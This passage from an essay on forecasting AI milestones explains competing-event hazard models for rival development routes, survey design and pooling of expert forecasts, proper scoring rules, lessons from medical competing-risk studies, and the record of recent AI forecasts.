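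A forecaster can easily count infeasibility twice here. B's 33% already allows for a 50% chance that researchers don't get the method as far as a test. If she included in that 50% the possibility that the method doesn't exist, she shouldn't halve the 33%. She should keep it and find the hazard that fits it, which is about 0.11 a year if B is feasible. The ten-year forecast stays at 75%, but B's stand-alone chance of success by year twenty falls from 55% to 44%, and it can never pass 50%.

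She learns only slowly from waiting whether B is feasible. With a hazard of 0.04, a feasible route has an 82% chance of failing for five years, while an infeasible one is certain to. Five years without success therefore lower B's feasibility only from 50% to 45%, and ten years lower it to 40%. If work on B starts three years late, only two of the first five years count, and feasibility falls to 48%. If the hazard were 0.11 instead, five failed years would lower it to 37%. Failure is stronger evidence against a route that should have worked quickly, so a slow route can keep its supporters for decades.

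### Why a falling hazard need not mean growing difficulty

Route B's estimated hazard is 0.020 a year at the start (half of 0.04), 0.018 after five years without success and 0.016 after ten. The estimate falls even though the route itself hasn't changed. As with the two engineers' rival forecasts, each possibility has a constant hazard (here 0.04 or zero), and failure shifts weight towards the lower one. Laplace's rule and Davidson's formula also assume that the true chance per trial is constant, so only the estimate falls.

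Researchers who study AI agents have run into this problem with far more data. Several fitted curves to METR's results and concluded that an agent's hazard of failing declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the curves can't support this conclusion. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard within each task is constant or rising, because agents fail most of the hard tasks early and the tasks that remain are mostly easy.

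Running the same tasks again can separate the two explanations. If the tasks differ in difficulty, an agent that succeeds at a task once is likely to succeed at it again. On METR's earlier data, Zhao found evidence against a falling hazard for five leading models, though this rests on assumptions that can't be checked with the data. On METR's later data, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. Someone forecasting AI progress can't use this test, because nobody can rerun the history of AI research.

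The hazard can fall because research slows, as well as because forecasters change their beliefs. Demski expects the yearly chance of superintelligence to drop sharply if it hasn't arrived by 2030, partly because spending on computing clusters can't keep growing at its present pace, and slower growth in spending would slow research. He adds that failure by then would also count against deep learning, which would change what forecasters believe. A forecaster who copies his falling curve and then lowers it again because deep learning has disappointed would be counting the second reason twice.

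Partial success can help to tell the explanations apart. After ten years, a system built by route B might do a week of software engineering without help. If the hazard had fallen to 0.016 because the forecaster doubted that B was feasible, she should now raise it most of the way back to 0.04. If it had fallen because each step on route B was harder than the last, the result would show progress on only one step, and the month-long milestone could still be far away.

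## Asking experts and forecasters about routes

Much of the running example depends on one forecaster's guesses. Seventy years without success only loosely constrain her guess for route B, so she may want to ask other people for theirs. Most surveys of AI researchers ask for a single date, which doesn't show which route a respondent had in mind or whether he allowed for a halt. A short series of questions can reveal both, and lets her check the answers against one another.

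### A sequence of questions

In late 2026 she might ask these questions about the running example's test of twenty month-long assignments:

1. Total: "What is the probability that any AI system passes the test by the end of 2036? Allow for bans, wars and anything else that could delay or prevent a pass."
2. First place: "Which of these will come first by the end of 2036? Divide 100% between a pass by a system built on a large pretrained network (route A), a pass by a new learning method that does not start from one (route B), a pass by any other kind of system, a permanent halt to AI development, and none of these yet."
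3. Stand-alone: "Suppose no other kind of system ever passes and nobody halts AI development. Assume this route keeps getting the money and researchers you would expect while nobody has passed. What is the probability that it passes by the end of 2036?"

She asks the stand-alone question once for each route, and repeats the whole set for 2031 and 2046 to get a curve. She asks for the total first because seeing a list of routes can change people's estimate of it, and leaves the stand-alone question until last because it describes a scenario that nobody expects to happen.

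Some rules hold whatever the respondent believes about links between the routes. The chances he gives route A, route B and other systems of coming first must add up to his total. Each stand-alone figure must stay within Peterson's bounds, which run from that route's chance of coming first to the chance that anything on the list has happened. His total for 2046 can't be lower than his total for 2036.

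### One set of answers and its repair

Suppose an expert gives the answers in the middle column:

| By the end of 2036 | First answer | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Total: any system passes | 60% | 60% |
| Route A first | 52% | 39% |
| Route B first | 24% | 18% |
| Another kind of system first | 4% | 3% |
| Permanent halt first | 5% | 10% |
| None of these yet | 15% | 30% |
| Route A, stand-alone | 50% | 50% |
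| Route B, stand-alone | 20% | 25% |

The chances he gave the three routes of coming first add up to 80%, but he put the total at 60%. He also gave each route a better chance of coming first than of succeeding if it had no rivals, which is impossible.

The forecaster shows him the conflicting figures and asks which he would change, without suggesting an answer. He says he had thought hard about the 60%, but had answered the first-place question mainly by comparing the routes and left too little for "none of these yet". He multiplies the three route figures by 60/80, which makes them add up to 60% and keeps their proportions. He divides the other 40% between a halt and "none of these yet" in the same ratio as before. If he had trusted the route figures more, he would have raised the 60% to 80% instead, so the forecaster shouldn't rescale anyone's answers without asking.

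Route B's 20% is now possible but still looks odd. He gives a 52% chance that something else comes first, and his figures imply only a 2% chance that something else comes first and B still follows within the decade. She can compare his 20% with the chance B would have if the routes were independent and their hazards constant. He gives a 30% chance that no route succeeds, so the hazards add up to −ln 0.30, or 1.20, over the decade. He gives B an 18% chance of coming first, so B's share of the total hazard is 18/70 × 1.20, or 0.31. Its chance of succeeding within the decade would then be 1 − exp(−0.31), or 27%.

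He realises he had pictured investors abandoning route B after A's success, which the question had ruled out, and raises his estimate from 20% to 25%. He could also have kept it at 20%. His estimate can differ from the independent figure without contradiction, but he should give a reason, such as a belief that B is very unlikely to work in any future where A works quickly.

Surveys rarely let people correct their answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, excluded 12 machine-learning researchers whose probabilities did not rise with time as they should. A large survey can reasonably do this, but when only a handful of people know much about a route, the forecaster needs all of their answers.

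### Missing routes, split routes and good stories

The list of routes shown to experts and forecasters affects their answers. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people diagrams that sorted the possible causes of a car failing to start into branches, and varied which branches people saw and how detailed each one was. When a cause was left out, people should have moved its probability to the branch for everything else, but they mostly didn't.

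An "other" box doesn't make up for an incomplete list of routes to an AI milestone. If the forecaster leaves out brain emulation, respondents who would have given it 5% will probably add much less than 5% to "other" and spread the rest over the listed routes. She can reduce this problem by asking respondents to name routes themselves before they see her list.

*Fault Trees* also found that people judged a branch more important when it was shown as two branches. Adding detail without splitting the branch had only small effects. A survey that divided route B into "learning from experience" and "learning from the physical world" would therefore probably raise B's share, while a longer description of B as one route would distort it less.

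Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler generalised this in 1994. They found that when people judge the parts of an event separately, the probabilities tend to add up to more than the probability that they, or others like them, give the whole event. The expert's 80% and 60% show the same pattern. But 60% may be too low, since the list may have reminded him of a route he had forgotten. If he says it did, he should raise the total.

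A detailed story can also mislead. The story "a funding crash frees researchers from language models, and one of their start-ups finds a new learning method that passes the test by 2036" can't be more likely than the plain statement "a new learning method passes the test by 2036", because every future that fits the story also fits the statement. People often judge the story more likely anyway, a mistake that Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy in 1983. Rayhawk and colleagues, who cite their work, argue that policymakers who trust such stories neglect the broad range of other possibilities.

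Survey respondents are likely to overestimate the chances of a route with a famous company and a vivid plan behind it. The forecaster should therefore describe every route in about the same number of words, identify each by the feature that decides which route gets credit for the milestone, and leave out how it might succeed.

### How wording moves the date

The gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts discussed earlier shows how much a milestone's wording can affect the date researchers give. Both dates come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). The 2047 date is for *high-level machine intelligence*, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 2116 date is for *full automation of labour*, when machines could do the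 same for every occupation.

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive with the first or soon after, yet the dates are 69 years apart. In both questions, respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption. That conflicts with Sarma and colleagues' description of full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, a requirement that would explain some of the delay.

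Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, and mention two other differences. One is that only the question about tasks asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This probably explains little of the gap between the median waits, which were 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations. If the yearly chances of the milestone and of a permanent halt to science both stayed constant, the halt would have to be about as likely each year as the milestone to produce a gap that large.

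The order of questions seems a better explanation. Before estimating when all jobs would be automated, people gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then for an occupation they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will naturally give a late date for all jobs, while someone asked about "every task" may picture an average task. A survey could test this by showing respondents both of their dates and asking them to reconcile the two.

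The gap persisted in AI Impacts' next survey, which was conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the new dates as 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations, 56 years apart. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 email addresses, had a response rate of about 10%, and used 1,580 responses. Researchers at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its sample. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they don't reflect most of the recent progress.

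AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* found that people report the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations, and it proposes a single estimate that combines them. Combining them makes sense for a reader who thinks both questions describe one event. A forecaster writing a new survey would do better to choose one definition.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a probability or a number of years. In the 2023 survey, half the respondents gave the probability of reaching the milestone within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half gave the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. For high-level machine intelligence, the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance within 34 years, and the fixed-probabilities group gave the same chance within 17 years. Zhang and colleagues found the same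 effect in 2019, when fixed probabilities produced estimates of the time remaining that were 57% shorter.

This could badly distort a comparison of routes. A median of 17 years corresponds to a constant hazard of about 0.04 per year, and a median of 34 years to about 0.02. If the forecaster asked about route A with fixed probabilities and about route B with fixed years, A could look twice as fast even if respondents thought the two were equally fast. She would then give A a 67% chance of coming first instead of 50%. She should use the same form for every route, and ideally ask half her respondents each way to see how much the form changes their answers.

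### What surveys have asked about routes

The best-known survey result about routes is that 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The survey was done for a report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society (AAAI, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the sample was 475 people, 67% of them academics and 53% from North America.

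The question behind the 76% had no deadline and asked about only one way of reaching AGI, so the result doesn't show that AGI is far away, although people often cite it as evidence of that. Two respondents could both give current methods a 20% chance of ever working, with a hazard of 0.10 a year if they do, but disagree about a new method, with one putting its hazard at 0.20 a year and the other at 0.01. Both would answer "unlikely", yet the first should give AGI an 88% chance of arriving within ten years and the second a 21% chance.

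The answer also depends on what counts as scaling. Reasoning models belong to route A in the running example, but a respondent could easily call their training method a new idea. This may be why the AAAI result differs so much from the Metaculus forecast of a 95% chance that the first AGI will be based on deep learning. A large advance within deep learning would fit both views. The survey is still useful evidence about route A's never-arrives share, at least if route A is defined narrowly, and the forecaster might raise that share in response.

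Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a smaller survey that asked about both dates and methods. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. Of these, 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. But 66% thought AGI was already here or at most five years away (22.3% said it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years). Since 52.4% and 66% add up to more than 100%, at least 18% of the sample must have held both views. We can't learn much about AI researchers in general from such a small sample, but it shows that some people hold this combination of views, which the usual reading of the AAAI survey leaves out.

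### A date that assumes arrival

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel about AI every month, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. It then asked what year they expected this to happen, assuming that it did.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave the first stage an 80% chance and forecast 2050 for the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, also gave the first stage an 80% chance, and their median year for the second was 2047.

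The 2050 date is therefore not the experts' date for even odds of AGI. Multiplying by the 80% leaves a 40% chance by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so even odds come in the late 2050s. (This is approximate, because the product of two medians need not be the median of the product.)

Asking in two stages is better than asking for a single date because it lets doubters express their doubt. But the missing 20% mixes several beliefs. A panelist might think that AGI is impossible, that it will come in 2110, that a catastrophe will come first, or that the panel will never agree. A forecaster who treats these as competing events would need to ask about each one separately.

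The definition is also demanding. AGI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The event being forecast is a majority opinion that AGI has been reached, which could form well after the ability exists.

Questions about what a panel will say are easy to misreport. For an earlier survey, the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario. The average answer was 23%. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first published this as the probability of rapid progress, then corrected it after criticism from the blogger titotal. The expected share of panelists choosing a scenario can differ greatly from the scenario's probability. If every panelist were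 certain that exactly 23% would choose the rapid scenario, the average answer would be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

A comment under titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* adds that the baseline scenario in the same question seemed more optimistic than the forecasts on Metaculus and in an earlier expert survey. If so, panelists who expected less progress than the baseline had trouble expressing that view.

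The same confusion could arise over routes. Suppose a hybrid system is likely to pass the test, and everyone expects 30% of experts to credit route B. Respondents asked about shares would put B at 30%, even though B would almost certainly not get the credit under a majority rule. The forecaster should ask for the probability that B meets the rule for being first.

### Pooling the answers

Once she has consistent answers from several people, she can still make them inconsistent by combining them badly. Take three experts' forecasts for ten years:

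| | Route A first | Route B first | Neither | Either route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 60% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Expert 2 | 20% | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Expert 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| Median of each column | 20% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Mean of each column | 30% | 23% | 47% | 53% |

The medians do not add up, even though each expert's figures do. They give a 70% chance that one of the two routes succeeds but only 30% for the routes themselves. Means always add up, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. They also follow the rules for stand-alone figures, as long as the forecaster keeps each expert's weight the same across all columns and dates.

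One extreme answer can move a mean a long way, especially in a small group. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averaged the curves. Zhang and colleagues instead took the median across respondents of each of the two numbers that define a curve, citing evidence that this gives more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers. In 2019, the two methods gave nearly the same median date but different probabilities for early and late dates.

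A forecaster who prefers a robust method can apply it only to the total, then divide that total between the routes in proportion to their means. Here the median total of 70% would be split into 39% for A and 31% for B.

Another popular method is to multiply the experts' probabilities for each outcome together, take the appropriate root, and rescale the results to add up to 100%. But the chance it gives that either route succeeds depends on how she divided the outcomes. It is 49% if she uses the table's three outcomes and 53% if she uses just "either" and "neither". Averaging the probabilities gives the same chance with both divisions, which seems to me a strong reason to prefer it for this purpose.

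Zhang and colleagues point out that the smooth curve they fitted, a gamma distribution, always rises to 100% eventually, even for somebody who thinks the milestone may never arrive. This matters more for a route than for AGI in general, because people often doubt that a route can work at all. The forecaster can ask directly for the probability that the milestone never arrives, fit the curve to the remaining probability, and scale it to level off below 100%.

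She should calculate each expert's chance that at least one route succeeds before averaging across experts, as she would with any hypothesis that affects several routes. Suppose one expert gives route A a hazard of 0.15 per year and route B 0.06, another gives them 0.05 and 0.02, and each thinks the routes are independent. Ignoring the halt, their chances that at least one route succeeds within ten years are 88% and 50%, which average to 69%. Averaging each route's stand-alone probabilities first and then combining the routes gives 72%, and averaging the hazards gives 75%. Both shortcuts ignore the experts' disagreement about AI progress as a whole.

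If she needs a pooled hazard for the yearly spreadsheet, she can recover it from the averaged forecast. For route k it is

h_k(t) = Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(t) hᵢₖ(t) / Σ wᵢ Sᵢ(t)

where wᵢ is the weight on expert i, Sᵢ(t) is that expert's probability that nothing has happened yet, and hᵢₖ(t) is the expert's hazard for the route. As with the two engineers' rival forecasts, the pooled hazard falls over time. For route A in the example, it starts at 0.10 and is about 0.07 after ten years without a success.

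## Testing competing-event models against simpler forecasts

The forecaster now has a hazard for each route and one for a halt, but most of them are guesses, so extending a single trend line might have worked just as well. Whether it would have depends on what the simpler forecast leaves out and how the two kinds of forecast score against actual events.

### Four simpler forecasts

With the halt included, the running example gives a 70% chance that the milestone arrives within ten years. Four simpler methods give quite different figures:

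| Method | Ten-year chance | What it leaves out | When the omission is small |
|---|---|---|---|
| One trend (route A alone) | 63% | Route B and the halt | The other hazards are far below A's |
| One expert's median (5.3 years) | 73% | The route, the shape of the curve and the chance of never arriving | The date of interest is near the median |
| Mixture of A and B | 55% | The halt, and the benefit of having two routes at once | One route has nearly all the weight |
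| Constant base rate | 3% to 12% | Everything AI systems have learned to do | Nobody has made measurable progress |

The trend is the strongest of the simpler alternatives to a competing-event model. If route B's annual hazard were 0.005 instead of 0.04, adding B to route A would raise the probability of reaching the milestone within ten years, assuming no halt, only from 63% to 65%. Raising A's hazard from 0.10 to 0.105 would have the same effect, and nobody knows A's hazard that precisely.

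A median is a good guide to the probabilities near its own date but a poor one far from it. To turn a median of 5.3 years into a probability curve, the forecaster has to assume a shape. A constant hazard gives a 73% chance of reaching the milestone by year ten, only three points above the full model, but 98% by year thirty, when the full model gives 87%. Most of that 11-point gap comes from futures in which development halts before the milestone is reached.

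The base rate comes from seventy years without AGI, which is a harder milestone, and uses values of Davidson's f between 2 and 300. But it has an advantage over the other forecasts because it covers routes nobody has thought to list.

If the forecaster wants only a date and all the hazards are constant, she doesn't need to model the routes separately. A single hazard of 0.14 gives the same dates as A and B together. Modeling the routes separately helps when she wants to know which will reach the milestone first, or when she expects one hazard to change while the other stays constant.

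### Scoring the route and the date

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. For both rules here, lower is better. The *Brier score* is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if not). The *logarithmic score* is −ln of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred.

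Both rules are *proper*, meaning that a forecaster gets the best score on average by reporting what she believes. A rule that used the absolute gap between forecast and outcome, instead of its square, would not be proper, because someone who believed an event had a 60% chance would get the best average score by saying 100%.

Suppose two people forecast what will have happened by year ten. One uses the competing-event model and gives a 50% chance that route A has reached the milestone first, 20% that route B has, 10% that development has halted, and 20% that none of these has happened yet. The other extends A's trend and gives a 63% chance that A has reached the milestone and 37% that nothing has happened yet.

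| State at year ten | Brier, competing events | Brier, single route | Logarithmic, competing events | Logarithmic, single route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A came first | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B came first | 0.94 | 1.53 | 1.6 | Infinite |
| A halt came first | 1.14 | 1.53 | 2.3 | Infinite |
| Nothing yet | 0.94 | 0.79 | 1.6 | 1.0 |

If route A reaches the milestone first, the single-route forecast scores better than the competing-event model because it assigned no probability to route B or a halt, but if route B gets there first, it scores much worse. One milestone therefore can't show which method is better.

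The comparison can also easily mislead when there are few races. Suppose the competing-event probabilities are exactly right. The single-route forecast still has the better Brier score if A wins or nothing happens, which is 70% of the time. Its average score is worse (0.76 against 0.66) only because it does so badly in the other 30%, when another route wins. The expected gap between the averages would reach twice its standard error only after about 36 independent races of this kind.

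A comparison that ignored routes and looked only at whether the milestone arrives within ten years would need far more races, about 700, to separate the two forecasts in the same way. The forecasts are 70% and 63%, and they are close partly because leaving out B makes the simpler one too low while leaving out the halt makes it too high.

The two rules also treat a forecast of zero probability differently. If a forecaster gives B no chance and B wins, her logarithmic score is infinite, while her Brier score can't exceed 2. If she had given B a 1% chance, her logarithmic score would be 4.6. *Teaching Models To Survive* (2024) prefers the logarithmic score as a measure of uncertainty. With only a handful of races, though, one surprise can decide the whole comparison under that rule, so it seems sensible to report both scores.

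### Scoring a race that is still going

The table counts "nothing yet" as a result, which is reasonable for a question about year ten. But a forecast made in 2026 should be possible to evaluate before 2036, and the table gives the same score whether a route wins in year one or year nine.

Guan (2021), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models*, solves both problems with one rule. If event j happens in year y, the score is

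−ln f_j(y)

where f_j(y) is the probability the forecaster gave to that event in that year. If nothing has happened by the last year on record, the score is −ln S(y), with S(y) her probability that nothing would have happened by then.

In the running example, if A succeeds in year four, the competing-event forecast scores 2.86 and the single-route forecast 2.65. If nothing has happened after four years, the scores are 0.64 and 0.40, because each year without an event adds the forecast's total hazard to its score, 0.16 for the first and 0.10 for the second. The single-route forecast will therefore have the lower, better score every year until B succeeds or a halt occurs, when its score becomes infinite. An annual review that compared the two methods before any event had occurred would favor the single-route forecast whether or not it was right.

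Guan proves that this rule is strictly proper (only the true probabilities get the best average score) as long as observation ends for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Scoring every forecast on a preset date meets that condition. A forecasting site that closed its question about a route when the route's backers gave up would violate it, because observation would end early for the least promising routes.

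Researchers with many cases can score forecasts at a fixed date, even if they lost track of some cases before then, by giving extra weight to the cases they could follow. If similar cases had an 80% chance of staying under observation that long, each one that did counts 1.25 times to make up for those that were lost. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) describes this weighting as the standard way to adapt ordinary scoring rules to censored data, and *Survival Models* (2024) gives Brier and logarithmic versions for each competing event. The weighting doesn't help with a single AI milestone because there are no similar cases to stand in for it.

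### What happened in medicine

Medical researchers have thousands of finished cases, so they can measure the error from ignoring competing events. *Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* (2018) pooled 55 studies that reported both a Kaplan-Meier estimate, which treats competing events as censoring, and the cumulative incidence, which accounts for them. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was on average 1.41 times the cumulative incidence, and 2.36 times in studies where competing events were frequent. The ratio for route B in the running example is 1.65 (33% to 20%), so the invented numbers are not extreme.

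The practice is also common. Austin and Fine reviewed 40 randomized trials from leading journals and found that competing risks could have affected 31 of them. Of those 31, 24 reported a Kaplan-Meier analysis and five used cumulative incidence to estimate risk. *The importance of considering competing risks in recurrence analysis of intracranial meningioma* found that 159 of 169 papers published since 2020 on the return of one kind of brain tumour used Kaplan-Meier. Some of these authors may have wanted the stand-alone figure, but it seems unlikely that nearly all of them did.

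A more useful test for a forecaster is whether a published prediction came true. *Lessons learnt when accounting for competing events in the external validation* (Ramspek, Teece and colleagues, 2021) checked a formula that doctors use to predict kidney failure. The formula's developers had treated patients who died before their kidneys failed as censored. The check covered 13,489 Swedish patients with advanced kidney disease, more of whom died without kidney failure than developed it.

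| Group and period | Average predicted risk | Observed, counting deaths as competing events |
|---|---|---|
| All patients, 2 years | 17% | 16% |
| All patients, 5 years | 41% | 31% |
| Aged 70 or over, 5 years | 34% | 19% |

Ignoring deaths before kidney failure caused little error over two years, when 16% of patients had died without kidney failure. Over five years, that share rose to 25% and the error became serious, especially for older patients. Among the tenth of older patients with the highest predicted risk, the formula's average prediction was 89%, but only 52% developed kidney failure.

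Most worryingly, an ordinary check would have missed all this. When Ramspek and colleagues calculated the "observed" five-year risk by Kaplan-Meier, it matched the predicted 41% exactly, because the test contained the same mistake as the formula. A forecasting site could easily repeat the mistake with AI routes. If it voided every question about an overtaken route and scored only the rest, forecasters who ignored overtaking could look perfectly calibrated.

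That study shows what goes wrong when a forecaster leaves out competing events, but not how much modelling them improves the forecast. Livingstone, Guthrie and colleagues (2022) directly compared the two approaches for heart disease and stroke in *Predictive performance of a competing risk cardiovascular prediction tool CRISK*. They built a Fine-Gray model, CRISK, with the same inputs as QRISK3, the tool recommended in England and Wales. They then tested both on almost a million people whose records they had not used to build CRISK.

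The two tools ranked patients almost equally well. In women, both had a C-statistic of 0.863, which is roughly the share of pairs in which the person with the higher predicted risk falls ill first. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. But CRISK overstated the risk less than QRISK3 did for older people and those with other illnesses, who often die of something else. For young people at low risk of dying, the choice of tool made little difference.

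Livingstone and colleagues also added a score for other illnesses to predict the competing deaths better. This further improved calibration but worsened the C-statistic in men from 0.833 to 0.819. At the 10% risk threshold, 73,029 women would have qualified for statins under this version, compared with 79,825 under QRISK3, and doctors would have had to treat 34 women instead of 36 to prevent one case. These gains are modest, and the comparison slightly favored the new models because they came from the same database as the test records.

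In medicine, competing-event models clearly help when rival events are common and the forecast covers a long period. In AI, a ten-year forecast for route B meets both conditions, but a two-year forecast for route A probably meets neither.

### The record of AI forecasts

AI forecasters have a much shorter record, mostly on benchmark scores and revenue rather than development routes. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders and himself. Many of the forecasts came from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

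| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
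| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most of the panel's, so the panel underestimated progress by more than he did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders overestimated progress, but their error was smaller. Todd suggests that reading their "six months" as six to 18 months would have given fairly accurate forecasts.

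The largest forecasting error was in maths. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one. Mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof, but Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. He had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

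These misses are weaker evidence than their number suggests. They all come from the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one surprise than to five. Todd also chose which forecasts to include. Three of his own five formal forecasts fell within his stated ranges, and he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far.

The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction, by expecting progress to be too fast. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the pace in the group's scenario, so a year of progress in the scenario took about 18 months in reality. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Revenue was higher than in the scenario, where the largest AI company earned $38 billion a year in September 2026. Anthropic was earning around $65 billion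 a year at that time. The group graded itself, but its predictions were specific enough for others to check.

Cotra's biological anchors forecast is harder to grade because transformative AI had not arrived when Astral Codex Ten judged her conclusion twenty years too late. That judgment compares her date with current expectations, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) describes as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s. If those expectations are wrong, her date might turn out to be more accurate than it now seems.

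### Missing routes or wrong rates?

A competing-event model would have helped these forecasters only if their errors came from leaving out routes, rather than from misjudging how fast the routes they listed would progress.

Todd's errors were mostly about speed. In March 2025 he named four drivers of progress: training on more data, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer, and software that lets models act as agents. He expected all four to keep working through 2028, and so far they have. But progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old and new trends. He also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. On a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, so low scores can climb very quickly.

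AI 2027's error was also one of pace. People disagree about what caused Cotra's error. One explanation is that she underestimated how fast algorithms improve, a subject on which only one study existed when she wrote. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that her serious mistake was her estimate of how much computation AGI needs. If so, the error was in the threshold, and a model with more routes would have had the same error.

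The answer depends partly on how one divides the routes. Someone who counts reasoning models as a new route could say that forecasters in 2020 missed a route, while in the running example, where reasoning models belong to route A, those forecasters set A's hazard too low. Both descriptions fit the record, so a forecaster can learn which kind of error she made only if she lists her routes in advance.

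An error in the leading route's rate can easily affect the forecast date more than omitting another route does. Without the halt, doubling A's hazard raises the ten-year chance of reaching the milestone from 63% to 86%, while adding B raises it to 75%. A forecaster with limited time should probably work on the estimate of A's rate, unless someone will act on which route comes first.

However, past AI forecasts were unlikely to reveal the effect of leaving out a route. Most covered one or two years, on tests where one kind of system was already far ahead. In the running example, B comes first within 18 months only about 5% of the time, so a forecast that omitted it would rarely look wrong. The Mathematical Olympiad is a partial exception, because a forecaster who had followed only formal provers would have missed the first gold.

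### The test that nobody has run

No published test seems to score competing-event models against simpler ones on AI milestones. More generally, Sarma and colleagues say that the field has too few resolved forecasts to measure anyone's calibration, and that no independent party regularly validates the influential models.

Smaller milestones could supply some of the missing cases. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, meaning that the leading models' scores were too close to distinguish between them. Saturation isn't itself a milestone, because leading models can bunch together at a low score. A researcher would have to set a pass mark for each benchmark and define the routes by something outsiders can see, such as whether the developer had trained the model to reason at length. She would then use each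 method to make a forecast from data available when the benchmark appeared, and score the forecasts with Guan's rule.

This test has three problems. First, language models won nearly all of these races, so the test would provide little evidence about routes that differ as much as A and B. Second, anyone who chose the routes today would know which ones had worked, which favors the forecasting model with more routes. Third, one good AI model can pass many benchmarks in the same month, so the results are not independent. If the score differences had a pairwise correlation of 0.3, 29 benchmarks would provide about as much information as three independent races, and the earlier example needed 36.

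Forecasters could avoid hindsight by testing the models on future benchmarks. Whenever a new benchmark appears, they could register both a competing-event forecast and a simpler one with little effort, which would add several test cases a year.

### How simple should the model be?

The best argument for a simple model is that the forecaster has almost no data. The running example began with three hazards. If she lets A's hazard change once, gives B a chance of being infeasible and a delayed start, links the routes, and allows for random pauses, she has to choose nine numbers and can check them against only one unfinished race.

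A forecaster can also reach the answer she expected more easily with a model that has nine adjustable numbers than with one that has two. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, one reader suggested that social pressure had largely determined Cotra's final date, and that if she had used a better figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Another commenter replied that she had only one study to work from, and so had little freedom with that figure. The reader answered that her later update changed about five other things, all of which moved the date earlier. Nobody can prove what she would have done with a different figure.

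Extra detail may also barely change the forecast date. Lifland and colleagues report that their simple extrapolation of coding uplift gives similar results to their full model. This similarity doesn't show that either version is accurate.

Adding only some of the missing parts to a simple model can make it worse. The full model gives 70%, and route A alone gives 63%. Adding the halt but not route B lowers the forecast to 58%, further from the full model's, because omitting the halt had partly offset omitting route B.

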